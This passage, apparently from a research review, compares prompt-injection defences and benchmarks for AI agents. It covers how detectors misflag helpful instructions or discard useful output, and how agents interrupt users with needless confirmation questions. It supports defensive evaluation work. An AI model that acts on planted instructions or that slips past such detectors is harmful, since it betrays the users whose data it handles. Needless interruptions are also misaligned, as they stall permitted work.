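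Attack success alone is not enough to judge a defence. ProtectAI and CaMeL do very well on that measure, but ProtectAI's detector confused helpful instructions with hostile ones, and CaMeL wrote its plan before it had read the instructions it needed. PromptGuard2 did no harm on clean pages, but when it detected an attack it discarded the tool's whole output, including the information the user wanted. These results come from an older model and a standard attack text, so they are more useful for comparing how defences fail than for predicting how often current agents will fail.

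*AutoDojo* (2026) sorts AgentDyn's tasks by how much the user leaves open. Eighteen are fully specified, 30 leave details open, and 12 leave open what the agent should do. A placement test could vary this too by running each case with both a precise request and a vague one, such as "do whatever the page requires".

Tests of a detector should include helpful instructions as well as hostile ones. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides text into instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that support it, and text with no instructions. In one example, a grammar tool returns the advice "simplify complex sentences" to a writing assistant, and a detector might flag it because it is a command. In the paper's experiments, a classifier trained on all three categories caught hostile instructions better than one trained only to separate hostile text from everything else.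 The paper's examples are synthetic and don't vary where on a web page an instruction appears.

None of these benchmarks tests the same necessary notice in the main text, a footer, an image description and a header, so none can show how much useful information an agent misses in each place. They also provide little evidence about how often agents ask needless questions. In AgentDyn, agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, for example before using a one-time passcode from an email. Li and colleagues therefore told them to complete every task without asking, much as Chen and colleagues did with BrowseSafe++. This lets the researchers measure what an agent does when nobody can answer, but not how often it would have interrupted its user, or whether it would have asked about the extra £6 or about something trivial.
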